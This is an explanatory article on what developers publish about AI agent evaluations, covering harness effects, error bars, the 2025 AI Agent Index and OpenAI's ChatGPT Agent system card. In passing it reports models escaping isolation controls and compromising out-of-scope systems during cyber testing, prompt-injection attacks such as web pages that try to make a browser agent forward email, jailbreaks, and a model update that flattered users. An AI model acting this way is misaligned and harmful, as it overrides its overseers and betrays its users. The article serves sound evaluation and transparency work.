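# Evaluation results for deployed AI agents: what to publish and how often to refresh it

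## What is tested when an AI agent is evaluated, and what gets published

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it work through a task in several steps, such as reading files, running commands or filling in forms on a website. Companies test their agents before release and publish some of the results, such as the share of programming problems an agent solved, or how often hidden instructions on a web page diverted it from its user's request. Customers, regulators and researchers rely on these figures when they decide what to let an agent do. But a company can change part of an agent at any time without updating the published figures. Anyone who publishes a result therefore has to decide what information to include with it and how long readers can rely on it.

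### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the missing part as a loop in which software gives the model a prompt, carries out the action its output specifies, feeds back the result and repeats.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic describes its parts in *How Claude Code works*. When a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the model, one of several Claude models the user can choose, produces a request to run the test suite. The harness (everything around the model that lets it carry out a task, also called a scaffold) runs the suite and adds the error messages to the model's next input. The model then produces requests, in turn, to search for the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests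 again.

Each of those requests calls a tool. Claude Code comes with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web, and users can add more by connecting outside services. Its memory includes a file of standing instructions the user writes and a file of notes the model writes for itself. The first 200 lines or 25 KB of those notes, whichever comes first, load at the start of every session. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the harness replaces it with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early on.

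Permissions determine which actions need the user's approval. In manual mode the harness holds file edits and shell commands until the user agrees. In auto mode a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. That classifier is also a safeguard, as are the snapshots that the harness takes of files before editing them, so that the user can go back. (No snapshot will undo a change to a remote database.)

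Another layer is the sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on which files and network addresses a command can reach. Anthropic's glossary for the product lists it separately from permission rules. The separation matters because, as Gertler and colleagues explain, an agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete files in its own workspace without authorisation, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. If a company reports only "a security layer", its customers cannot tell which of these failures they face.

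All of this, including the model version and the settings, is the configuration. Two customers using the same release of Claude Code can have quite different configurations.

The choice of harness alone can change a score substantially. Gertler and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Mobile, a benchmark of mobile-app programming, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. On 50 tasks, those scores amount to one solved task and six. Gertler and colleagues also caution that the comparison did not hold computing effort equal, so some of the difference may come from one harness using more computation. They cite a gap that looks more reliable on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, where GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness made for the benchmark and 6.7% in a general-purpose one.

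Testers have begun to treat a model and its harness as one system. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) pairs nine models with five harnesses and counts each of the 45 combinations as a separate system. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

### Four kinds of claim

Readers of a test result usually want to know what the agent can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards hold, or whether it is better than another agent.

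Capability is what the agent can do. To measure it, testers try to draw out the agent's best work with a good harness and a generous budget, which is called elicitation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes propensity as what the agent *tends* to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) shows one way to separate the two. Each scenario sets a job that the agent can finish with either a safe tool or a harmful one (the harmful tools only simulate a dangerous capability), and further messages put the agent under pressure while the job remains unfinished. Because either tool would finish the job, lack of skill cannot explain choosing the harmful one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that some failures come from tendencies that distort an agent's decisions rather than from lack of ability. For example, an agent may fail a task because it guesses an answer it could have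 looked up.

A safeguard claim describes how often the filters, monitors and approval steps around the model stop an attack. The result is usually reported as an attack success rate, which means little unless the reader knows how much effort the testers put into the attacks. A comparison between two agents needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers capability, safeguards and comparison, and leaves propensity to later work in a footnote.

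Each of the four claims needs a different test set-up, so one number cannot support them all. Testers who want to know the most a model can do may remove its safeguards and let it run for a long time, but the result then applies to a version that isn't sold. To learn what the product tends to do, they have to test the version customers get.

Results can differ greatly between a research setup and a deployed product. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got past isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. The models were running without the safeguards used in OpenAI's deployed products. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI later reported from preliminary experiments that a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions sent ahead of every conversation) can cut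 the measured tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. This is the developer's own figure, from a single evaluation. Even so, a customer who assumed the product behaves like the research setup could overestimate this tendency a hundredfold. It would be more dangerous for a regulator to treat the product result as a limit on what the model can do.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) states the general principle that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the benchmark. In its example, a developer reports a score on questions that come with the source text, and a firm conducts its own study of memos that its staff reviewed. Both results can be sound, but neither can replace the other, and the firm's study may not show what would happen if the firm changed how the agent retrieves documents.

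Propensity is the hardest of the four to publish honestly, because it depends so much on where the agent works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that deal with other organisations' agents, whose design the tester cannot see. The less a company knows about operating conditions, the more its evaluation has to rely on capability. That seems right, but the publisher should still label the result as a measure of capability, not propensity.

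### Reading "70% of tasks"

Suppose a company puts one line on its product page: "our agent completes 70% of tasks". A reader who wants to use the figure still needs to know:

- which tasks, and what counted as completing one. Anthropic's guide gives the case of an agent that ends with a message that it has booked a flight, when the thing to check is whether the database contains a reservation.
- which configuration: the model version, harness, tools, reasoning setting, permissions and safeguards.
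- what budget of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), steps, time or money. In a comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, a single agent spent 20 minutes and \$9 on a game that did not work. The same model with the same prompt, in a fuller harness with several agents, spent six hours and \$200 on one that did.
- how many attempts the agent had at each task, and whether 70% is the average or the best of several.
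- who or what did the scoring: a program, another model or a person, and whether they worked for the company.
- the date of the test, which may be much earlier than the date of the page.

Scoring deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, with a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed such grading faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. The two scores don't show how much each change contributed.

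Then there is chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks that the testers could have used. If an agent completes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, with one pass-or-fail result for each, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

If an agent passes 70 out of 100 tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100} = 0.046$, or about 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the 70% score, from roughly 61% to 79%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

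A comparison between two agents is less certain than a single score, because both scores have error. If a rival agent completes 75 of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points when the two companies tested on separate sets of tasks, so a five-point lead could easily be due to chance. Miller recommends giving both agents the same tasks and analysing the difference task by task, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being easy for every agent. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two agents' scores, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points, which is still too large for a five-point lead to mean much.

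Even these error bars may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the standard method tends to understate uncertainty on small tests and advise against it below a few hundred tasks, so the interval for 100 tasks is only a rough guide. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which bugs from the same codebase are not, because an agent that fixes one will probably fix the others. Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the naive one on a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage. Tripling the standard error in the 100-task example would widen the interval to roughly 43% to 97%.

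Whether the test questions should be treated as a sample from a larger pool depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, according to the trade outlet Executive Gov. Customers nearly always care about accuracy on similar tasks in general, because their own tasks were not in the test.

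An agent's score can vary by chance even when the tasks stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the model's temperature (the control for randomness in its output) to zero did not remove the variation. An announced two-point improvement based on a single run may therefore be due to chance.

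In the same experiment, scores depended heavily on how attempts were counted. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of tasks on the first try. Its score rose to 52.9% when a task counted as solved if any of five tries succeeded, and fell to 15.5% when all five had to succeed. A company could report any of these figures as the share of tasks the agent "completes".

A reader also can't work out one of these figures from another. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time would pass three tries in a row about 42% of the time ($0.75^3$). That calculation works only if every task is equally hard. For the agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, it would predict five straight successes on about 0.5% of tasks, but the actual figure was 15.5%. The agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, which can't be seen from an average. For a customer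 who needs the same job done every day, the share of tasks solved on all five tries is probably the figure to ask for.

### Who publishes, and when a result goes stale

Developers began publishing evaluation results for models before agents were common. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes the model's intended uses and its measured performance under different conditions and for different groups of people. Developers of large language models later adopted the system card, a longer report on the testing and risks of a model or product, usually issued at launch. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. Some developers and researchers now also write agent cards, which list an agent's tools, memory and monitoring. Gertler and colleagues object that a record made at release can go out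 of date when someone changes the available tools or the permission policy independently.

Organizations other than the model developer can also publish evaluation results. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model knows its own harness and users. Descript, whose agent edits video, regularly runs one set of tests for quality and another to catch anything a change has broken. A business customer's own tasks are the most relevant tests, but the customer has little commercial reason to publish the results. Outside evaluators can run many agents through the same test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, covers 21,730 runs and separates the effect of the model from that of the harness.

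El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish three reasons for testing: a builder checks that nothing has broken, a user ranks the options, and a scientist tries to measure an ability. They blame much of the confusion over benchmarks on treating these tests as interchangeable. The result of a builder's check is the easiest to misread. Anthropic's guide recommends moving tasks that an agent has mastered into this kind of test, where the pass rate should be near 100%. A score of 98% there means that the latest update did little damage, but a reader who saw it on a product page could mistake it for a measure of the agent's ability.

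A result is stale once it no longer reflects the deployed agent, its users or its attackers, or if the test behind it is invalid. The agent can change under the same name. Claude Code version 2.1.283, for example, made auto mode the starting permission mode for all interactive terminal sessions, not just those on certain subscription plans. The agent's users or their tasks can change, so that a test built from last year's requests covers work people no longer give it. Attackers can study the safeguards a developer has just tested and find a way around them that the testers never tried. The test can stop being useful because its answers have leaked into training data or because agents now solve nearly all of it, or someone may discover that the scoring was wrong from the start.

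## What the developers of thirty agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent AI agents had made public by 31 December 2025. For 25 of the 30, it found no results from the developer's own safety tests. Without published results to interpret, questions about configuration, budget and scoring don't arise for these agents.

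### How the survey worked

Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates by querying chatbots with web search, then narrowed the list with three sets of criteria. First, a system had to have enough agency to work with little supervision, plan towards a broad goal, change things in its environment and handle varied tasks. In practice, this meant write access to a computer and at least three tool calls without help. Second, it had to show impact through public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least \$1 billion, or the developer's membership of a group such as the Frontier Model Forum. Third, it had to be a public, general-purpose product that customers could use without software engineering skills. This requirement excludes GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but not Claude Code, which can do other kinds of work by writing code.

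The final list has 12 chat agents, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise agents. The enterprise agents are mostly platforms that businesses use to set up their own agents for jobs such as updating sales records.

Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its name and price to its memory and safety testing, and a second annotator checked every entry. They used only public information and ran no tests. On 12 December 2025 they sent the draft entries to the companies, which had until 11 January to correct them. About 23% responded, but they gave substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents, so most entries rely on what outsiders could find.

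*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition covering the end of 2024, recorded 33 fields of information on 67 systems. It found public information on internal safety evaluations for five of them, or 7.5%. The rise to five of 30, or 17%, in the 2025 edition probably isn't evidence of progress, because the 2024 list included 18 academic projects and many specialised coding agents, and the 2025 edition kept only nine of the old fields unaltered.

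### The empty fields

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and known incidents. Across 30 agents that makes 240 entries, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no information | Share in the paper | Share in the press release |
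|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% | 63% |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 64% |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% | 43% |

The last column comes from the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release of February 2026, which ranks browser agents as the least documented. The paper ranks enterprise agents last. The press release and an earlier version of the paper both report 198 empty fields out of 1,350, while the later version reports 227. The press release also reports known security incidents or concerns for five agents instead of eight. This section uses the figures from the later version, written for FAccT, a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency held in June 2026. The order of browser and enterprise agents is not very reliable in any case, because there are only five browser agents and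 a single field changes their share by 2.5 points.

The difference between the safety fields and the other fields is much larger. In the eight safety fields, 56% of entries are empty, compared with about 8% (92 of 1,110) in the other fields. Some of this difference is due to the choice of fields, since the others include the agent's name and website, which no developer has a reason to hide.

Even the eight safety fields do not all hold test results. Guardrails and sandboxing describe how a product works, and an empty incidents field may only mean that nothing has gone wrong in public. The more telling figures are the separate counts:

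- 25 of 30 agents have no published internal safety results.
- 23 of 30 have no information on third-party testing.
- 9 of 30 have published scores on capability benchmarks.
- Four have a system card of their own.

By contrast, only five agents have no documented compliance standards, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Those standards cover how a company manages information security. Certification can reassure customers about stored data, but it does not measure how often the agent follows an attacker's instructions.

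Staufer and colleagues argue that developers are much more open about capability than about safety, and call this "a weaker form of 'safety washing'". The evidence clearly supports this for product features. The gap in measured results is narrower than the phrase suggests, because nine of the 30 agents have capability scores and five have internal safety results. A buyer would find no capability score for the other 21.

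The count of four system cards is also uncertain. The paper lists ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in its findings, but in its case study it describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two products with a dedicated card. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use also does not appear under that name in the list of 30 agents on the AI Agent Index website. Four is therefore probably the maximum. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the agents operate at "frontier levels" of autonomy, so even a count of four leaves nine of these with no published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

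### Three agents, three degrees of control

The paper's case studies suggest that some developers could publish far more than they do, while others face a harder problem. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy on five levels according to the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work, at level 4 the user steps in only to approve an action or help when the agent gets stuck, and at level 5 the user can only watch.

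ChatGPT Agent runs at levels 2 to 4. OpenAI makes the model and the harness, and hosts the virtual computer the agent works on. The agent needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. OpenAI published a system card for this product that covers, among other things, cyber capabilities, autonomy and attempts to get around its rules. It could do so because it controls nearly everything customers receive.

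Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent that runs at levels 4 to 5 and does not stop for approval once a task has begun. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. But Staufer and colleagues found no safety results, third-party tests or benchmark scores for Comet itself. Security researchers reported several prompt-injection vulnerabilities in it during 2025. Perplexity's lack of control over the websites Comet visits does not seem a good explanation for the missing results, because OpenAI has no such control either and still published results for an agent that works on the open web.

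HubSpot's Breeze differs in that business customers finish building the agents themselves, by filling in a template. The agents can then run at level 5, triggered by an event such as a change in a database. Approval is on by default, but automatically triggered agents can work in the background without it. Breeze agents mostly act on the business's own databases and customer records, which limits the damage they can do outside it. HubSpot lists compliance certificates and a penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in) by PacketLabs, but doesn't disclose the test's method or results.

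The survey found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the thirty agents, so seven should have some. But Staufer and colleagues name documented tests for only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. The other four may be cases like Breeze, where a company mentions a test but publishes nothing that a reader could use.

### Whether a model's system card covers the agent

The survey's counts depend heavily on how annotators treated tests of a model alone. They did not accept these as tests of an agent built on the model unless the developer put them in proper context. Almost all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose makers publish system cards, so a builder might say that someone has already tested the important part.

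Staufer and colleagues reply that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its model. For example, an attacker might plant instructions on a web page for a browser agent to forward the user's email. A model card may report how often the model ignores such instructions in the developer's own test. But whether the email is sent also depends on whether the agent can open the mailbox and whether it must ask before sending, and the agent's builder decides both. The harness can also make a model look safer, as it did in OpenAI's experiments on out-of-scope attacks.

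The builder's argument is stronger for capability evaluations. If a model's developer has tried hard to draw out dangerous biological knowledge and found little, a company building a scheduling agent on that model gains almost nothing by repeating the work. Staufer and colleagues note that agents' dependence on a few models could simplify evaluation, because evaluators can concentrate on those models.

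Their own entry for Claude Code shows how hard the rule is to apply. Claude Code is the only agent in the survey with information in all eight safety fields. Four of them (risks, internal results, third-party testing and benchmarks) point to the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to the entry, that card has a section on agentic misuse and results from an external red-teaming benchmark for tool use. But the entry also records that users can choose any Claude model and that the default depends on their subscription, so the card covers only one of the models Claude Code can run.

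This is defensible because Anthropic makes both the model and the harness, so its model tests may be closer to the product than OpenAI's are to Breeze. Still, a stricter annotator might have left those four fields empty, and a more lenient one might have credited other agents with their model's card. It is safer to read "25 of 30" as the number of agents with no safety results tied to the product than as the number whose risks nobody has examined.

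A model card can reasonably substitute for an agent's own evaluation results when the property being tested comes from the model, as dangerous knowledge mostly does, and the builder states which model version the agent uses. Approval rules, sandboxing and resistance to attack through particular tools have to be tested on the agent itself. Breeze falls short even on naming the version, because its platform automatically picks among OpenAI's models and a customer may not know which model card to read.

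Builders who rely on model developers' documents may also find less in them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a separate annual survey, notes that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what model developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The major gaps the report lists are in training data, computing resources and effects after deployment, so the fall is only indirect evidence about the disclosure of safety tests.

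### What each company in the chain could publish

Platform builders cannot test every configuration of their agents, a difficulty that OpenAI does not have with ChatGPT Agent. Their customers write the instructions, connect the data and decide what triggers the agent. Nine of the 30 agents let the user choose among models from different providers, and 12 of the 13 enterprise agents accept outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting tools to models. If a platform offers five models and 20 tools that a customer can switch on or off, there are $5 \times 2^{20}$ possible configurations, or more than five million, before counting differences in instructions. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product, because the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

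A builder can still publish useful results without testing every configuration or knowing anything about its customers' businesses. HubSpot writes the templates that its customers fill in, so it could test each template as supplied and name the model it used. It could also test the most capable agent that a customer can readily set up, which is the version the survey's annotators assessed on such platforms. That would show customers something close to a worst case. Several platforms, including Zapier and Salesforce, offer guardrails as optional modules. If they published attack success rates with the modules on and off, customers could see how much protection the modules add.

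Model developers could make builders' work easier by publishing agentic tests with a full description of the harness, and by telling builders when the model behind a product name changes. If they aren't told, builders may not notice that their results have gone out of date.

The business customer is unlikely to publish test results, and a small firm may not have run any tests. It could still tell people who deal with its agent what the agent does without human approval. It could also report failures to the platform, which is well placed to combine reports from thousands of customers and publish the totals. Outside tools remain a problem for all of these parties, since even OpenAI has limited control over what another company's tool does. A builder who tests with such tools would need to record their versions with the results.

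Even if each of these companies published results for its own part, there would still be no result for the finished agent. A model that resists attack and a template that works as intended can still fail in combination once a customer connects a mailbox full of messages from strangers. For agents that can do serious damage, someone has to test the final combination, and only the customer, or an evaluator the customer gives access to, can do that. Staufer and colleagues warn that no single company is clearly responsible when responsibility is spread along the chain. Publishing more would show which company left a test undone, though it would not settle who is liable.

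### What an empty field can tell a reader

The annotators wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and reserved "None" for confirmed absence. The Comet browser shows why the distinction matters. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) discloses that Perplexity hired the security firm to test the browser's AI features before launch. The post appeared on 20 February 2026, seven weeks after the survey's cut-off, so Comet's entry was accurate about what was public even though an outside test had taken place. An unpublished test couldn't help anyone choosing a browser agent in December 2025. But the survey measures publication, and readers who treat it as a measure of how carefully companies test will judge some of them too harshly.

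The selection criteria favour large companies and leave out agents for a single field, such as law, whose developers may publish more or less than the developers in the sample. The annotators read documents only in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed disclosures in other languages.

Parts of the survey are also out of date. According to its entry for Claude Code, users must approve shell commands and file edits, but that stopped being the default in interactive terminal sessions when Anthropic switched them to auto mode. Staufer and colleagues accept corrections through an online form, but in June 2026 the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition. Anyone using an entry should check it against the developer's current documentation, especially for settings that a software update can change.

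## OpenAI's launch reports and its page of running safety results

ChatGPT Agent is one of the few products in the survey with its own system card. OpenAI launched it in July 2025 and had withdrawn it by early September 2026, so readers can compare its published results with the product from launch to withdrawal. Two months before the launch, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results. It promised to update the hub periodically because a system card gives results only as they stood at launch.

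### The agent's results in July 2025

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) uses the name "ChatGPT agent" for both a model and a product. The model is in the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. In the product, that model worked with a remote browser, a terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive. A column of scores headed "ChatGPT agent" can refer to either. OpenAI states that the prompt injection scores cover the model without the monitors, filters and confirmation steps around it, but for most other tests, readers have to work out from the description which one was tested.

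| What OpenAI tested | What it seems to have tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing disallowed requests in difficult conversations | The model | Safe output in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the topic |
| Resisting known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) | The model | Safe output in about 99% of cases |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | The model | 89% refused |
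| Asking the user before acting | The model with its tools | 91% overall; at least 99.9% for payments, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions |
| Not sharing sensitive data by mistake | The agent, by hand | 8 of 8 tasks passed |
| Breaking into a simulated network | The model in a separate Linux harness, without browsing | Solved only with partial solution code |
| Helping novices answer questions about biological weapons | A pre-release version of the product | No large improvement |

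The 91% for confirmations is probably too low, because OpenAI found that many recorded failures were scoring errors. The 89% refusal rate for financial tasks is worse than the 98% for Operator, the browser agent this product replaced, when it ran on o3.

Eight passes out of eight is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the tasks were a random sample, an agent that failed 31% of the time would still pass all eight about once in 20 tries ($0.69^8 \approx 0.05$). The card doesn't give the number of cases behind the confirmation rates.

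As a precaution, OpenAI also treated the launch as "High" in biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines when a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its earlier models were already close to the threshold and this one was slightly more capable. In the novice test, people trained in other sciences scored 44.7% on questions about one biological agent without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5% with it. On a second set of questions, they scored 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a smaller one.

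Some of the testing involved systems that customers never received. The UK AI Security Institute first tested o3 with an earlier set of safeguards. It found seven universal attacks (methods that work across many harmful requests), which also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. The card therefore reports the patches without an outside check that they worked.

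The agent seems to have changed during one outside test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was testing it through the ChatGPT website when the agent stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on the questions SecureBio had selected fell below o3's. OpenAI reported this in the card but did not explain what had happened. The lower scores might reflect a temporary fault or a configuration that some customers later used.

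OpenAI discloses much more about how it ran its capability tests. For example, it ran 16 attempts at each hacking challenge and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. It also replaced the challenge set with a harder one, on which models score roughly 30–50% lower, and reran o3 and o4-mini so that readers could still compare them with the new agent.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that the agent scored 27.4% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and beat OpenAI's earlier models by a wide margin. According to a footnote, the agent had a browser, a terminal and up to 128,000 tokens per answer, while the earlier models could run Python code but had no browser or terminal and up to 100,000 tokens. These details matter because they show that the margin measures the model and its extra tools together, which suits a customer choosing a product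 but not a researcher comparing models.

### Which results still applied after launch

On launch day the card described the product reasonably well, except where it reported tests of earlier versions. It also listed three restrictions that OpenAI said it might revisit: ChatGPT's memory was off, the terminal had very limited network access, and "watch mode" paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. Relaxing any of these would have been a good reason to repeat the injection tests, because it could have made an attack easier or its consequences worse.

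It is hard to tell whether OpenAI relaxed them. The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) have only two entries, one for the launch and one for an extension to Enterprise and Edu plans on 8 August 2025. Neither mentions a new model, tool or safeguard. But the surviving copy is undated and may come from soon after the second entry, so later changes may be missing from it.

The model behind ChatGPT agent may have changed by the end of 2025. The AI Agent Index's entry, *ChatGPT Agent*, lists GPT-5.1, two versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o as the available models, not the relative of o3 that OpenAI had tested. If the list is right, the card's refusal and confirmation rates no longer described the agent. But the annotators may have copied the general ChatGPT menu instead of identifying what ran in agent mode, in which case the rates may still have applied. OpenAI could have settled the question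 with one dated line about the model in its release notes.

The browser has also changed since the card, which covers a remote browser on OpenAI's computers. In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with built-in agent functions that runs on the user's own machine. It later scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved those functions into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. The new ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser instead, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent*. The remote browser's attack success rate can't be assumed to hold for Atlas or the desktop app's browser, because they may differ in which accounts the agent can reach and when it must stop.

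OpenAI launched the successor, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026 and announced it in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). It uses Codex technology and can work on a project for hours. By 5 September, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* carried a notice that the old agent was no longer available and that customers should use Work. The retirement date is unclear, but the page was last updated in mid-August. The same page still described agent mode as available on paid plans and referred readers to the 2025 card for its safeguards, although all the card's results described a product that no one could use any more.

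Customers also could not assume that Work behaved like the old agent. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, users complained that Work would not continue on a website once they had logged in, which the old agent could do. There were only a handful of complaints, but they suggest that OpenAI had changed a permission as well as a model. The new rule may well be safer, but the old confirmation rates can't show whether it is.

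### Finding the results for ChatGPT Work

A customer who wants test results for Work has to find out which models it runs and which version of each. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna for ordinary ChatGPT conversations but left the July versions running in Work and Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the versions by month and reports results for the August ones, so a reader who matched only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" would apply the wrong results to Work.

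Newer models soon followed the July versions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that GPT-6 Sol and Luna came to Work on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, when some customers' default setting also switched from Sol to Terra. OpenAI also let Work start tasks automatically when something changes in a connected app, such as a new message in a channel. This exposes the agent to more text from strangers even if the model stays the same.

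OpenAI publishes its system cards and their addenda on its *Deployment safety* website, whose stated purpose includes showing how deployed models perform in evaluations. On 24 November 2026 the site listed eight recent documents, including an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, so at least that model change came with a new report. None of the eight titles mentions ChatGPT Work or the always-on agents called "dots" that OpenAI introduced on 29 September. OpenAI may still have tested these products, since the list covers only recent documents and a model's card can include tests with tools. But a customer has to start with a report on the model and work out what it shows about the agent, whereas in July 2025 one document covered both.

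### The Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI opened the hub on 14 May 2025, after several months of criticism. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes it as a response to claims that the company was not taking safety seriously. *Safety evaluations hub* (이, 2025), a set of seminar slides based partly on Korean press reports, lists the complaints: OpenAI had rushed safety tests for some leading models, had published no technical report for others, and had released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April that, as OpenAI admitted, made the model flatter its users.

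The company's own reasons, in OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), were that readers should be able to follow safety over time and that older tests stop showing differences once every model does well on them. The hub opened with four categories:

- Disallowed content: whether a model refuses harmful requests, and whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones.
- Jailbreaks: whether it still refuses when the user tries known tricks, from an academic test set and from human testers.
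- Hallucinations: how often it gets facts wrong, on 4,000 short questions and a second set about people.
- Instruction hierarchy: whether it follows OpenAI's instructions over an app developer's, and the developer's over the user's.

The hub had no direct measure of flattery, the fault in the GPT-4o update. It also had almost nothing on agents. OpenAI limited the hub to text conversations and ran the factual questions without web access, while the agent's card gives results for the same questions with browsing on. The instruction tests come closest to testing prompt injection, but they cover only conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user, not instructions hidden in a web page. The hub also did not show whether an agent would ask before making a payment.

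There is little evidence about updates to the hub. An unofficial copy stored in February 2026 still has the date 14 May 2025, but whoever made it may have used an old version. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a tutorial stored the same month, describes the hub as including "Production Benchmarks", a test set that OpenAI called new in the agent's card of July 2025. OpenAI therefore almost certainly updated the hub at least once in its first nine months. It also still listed the hub in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, a document from October 2025.

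It is unclear whether the hub still runs in late 2026. The Deployment safety site did not mention it in November, and ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company web pages, recorded in September that OpenAI's main safety page directed readers to the "deployment safety hub" instead. OpenAI may have replaced its page of running results with a collection of dated reports without announcing the change.

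### Launch report or running page

A launch report has room for explanation. OpenAI's card for the agent describes failed attacks, small samples and a test that went wrong halfway through, none of which would fit in a table of scores. Separate launch reports also let readers see when a score has been corrected. In an earlier card, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 43% on a test of laboratory protocols with browsing on. It lowered that figure in the agent's card after removing more cases where the model could find the answers online. If OpenAI had overwritten the 43% on a running page, readers who had relied on it might never have learned that it was too high.

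But a series of launch reports doesn't show how one system changes over time. OpenAI warns in the August 2026 report that its policies, graders and test sets change, so readers should not generally compare its scores with those in older cards. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the comparison scores for models still in service come from their latest versions and may differ from those OpenAI published when the models launched.

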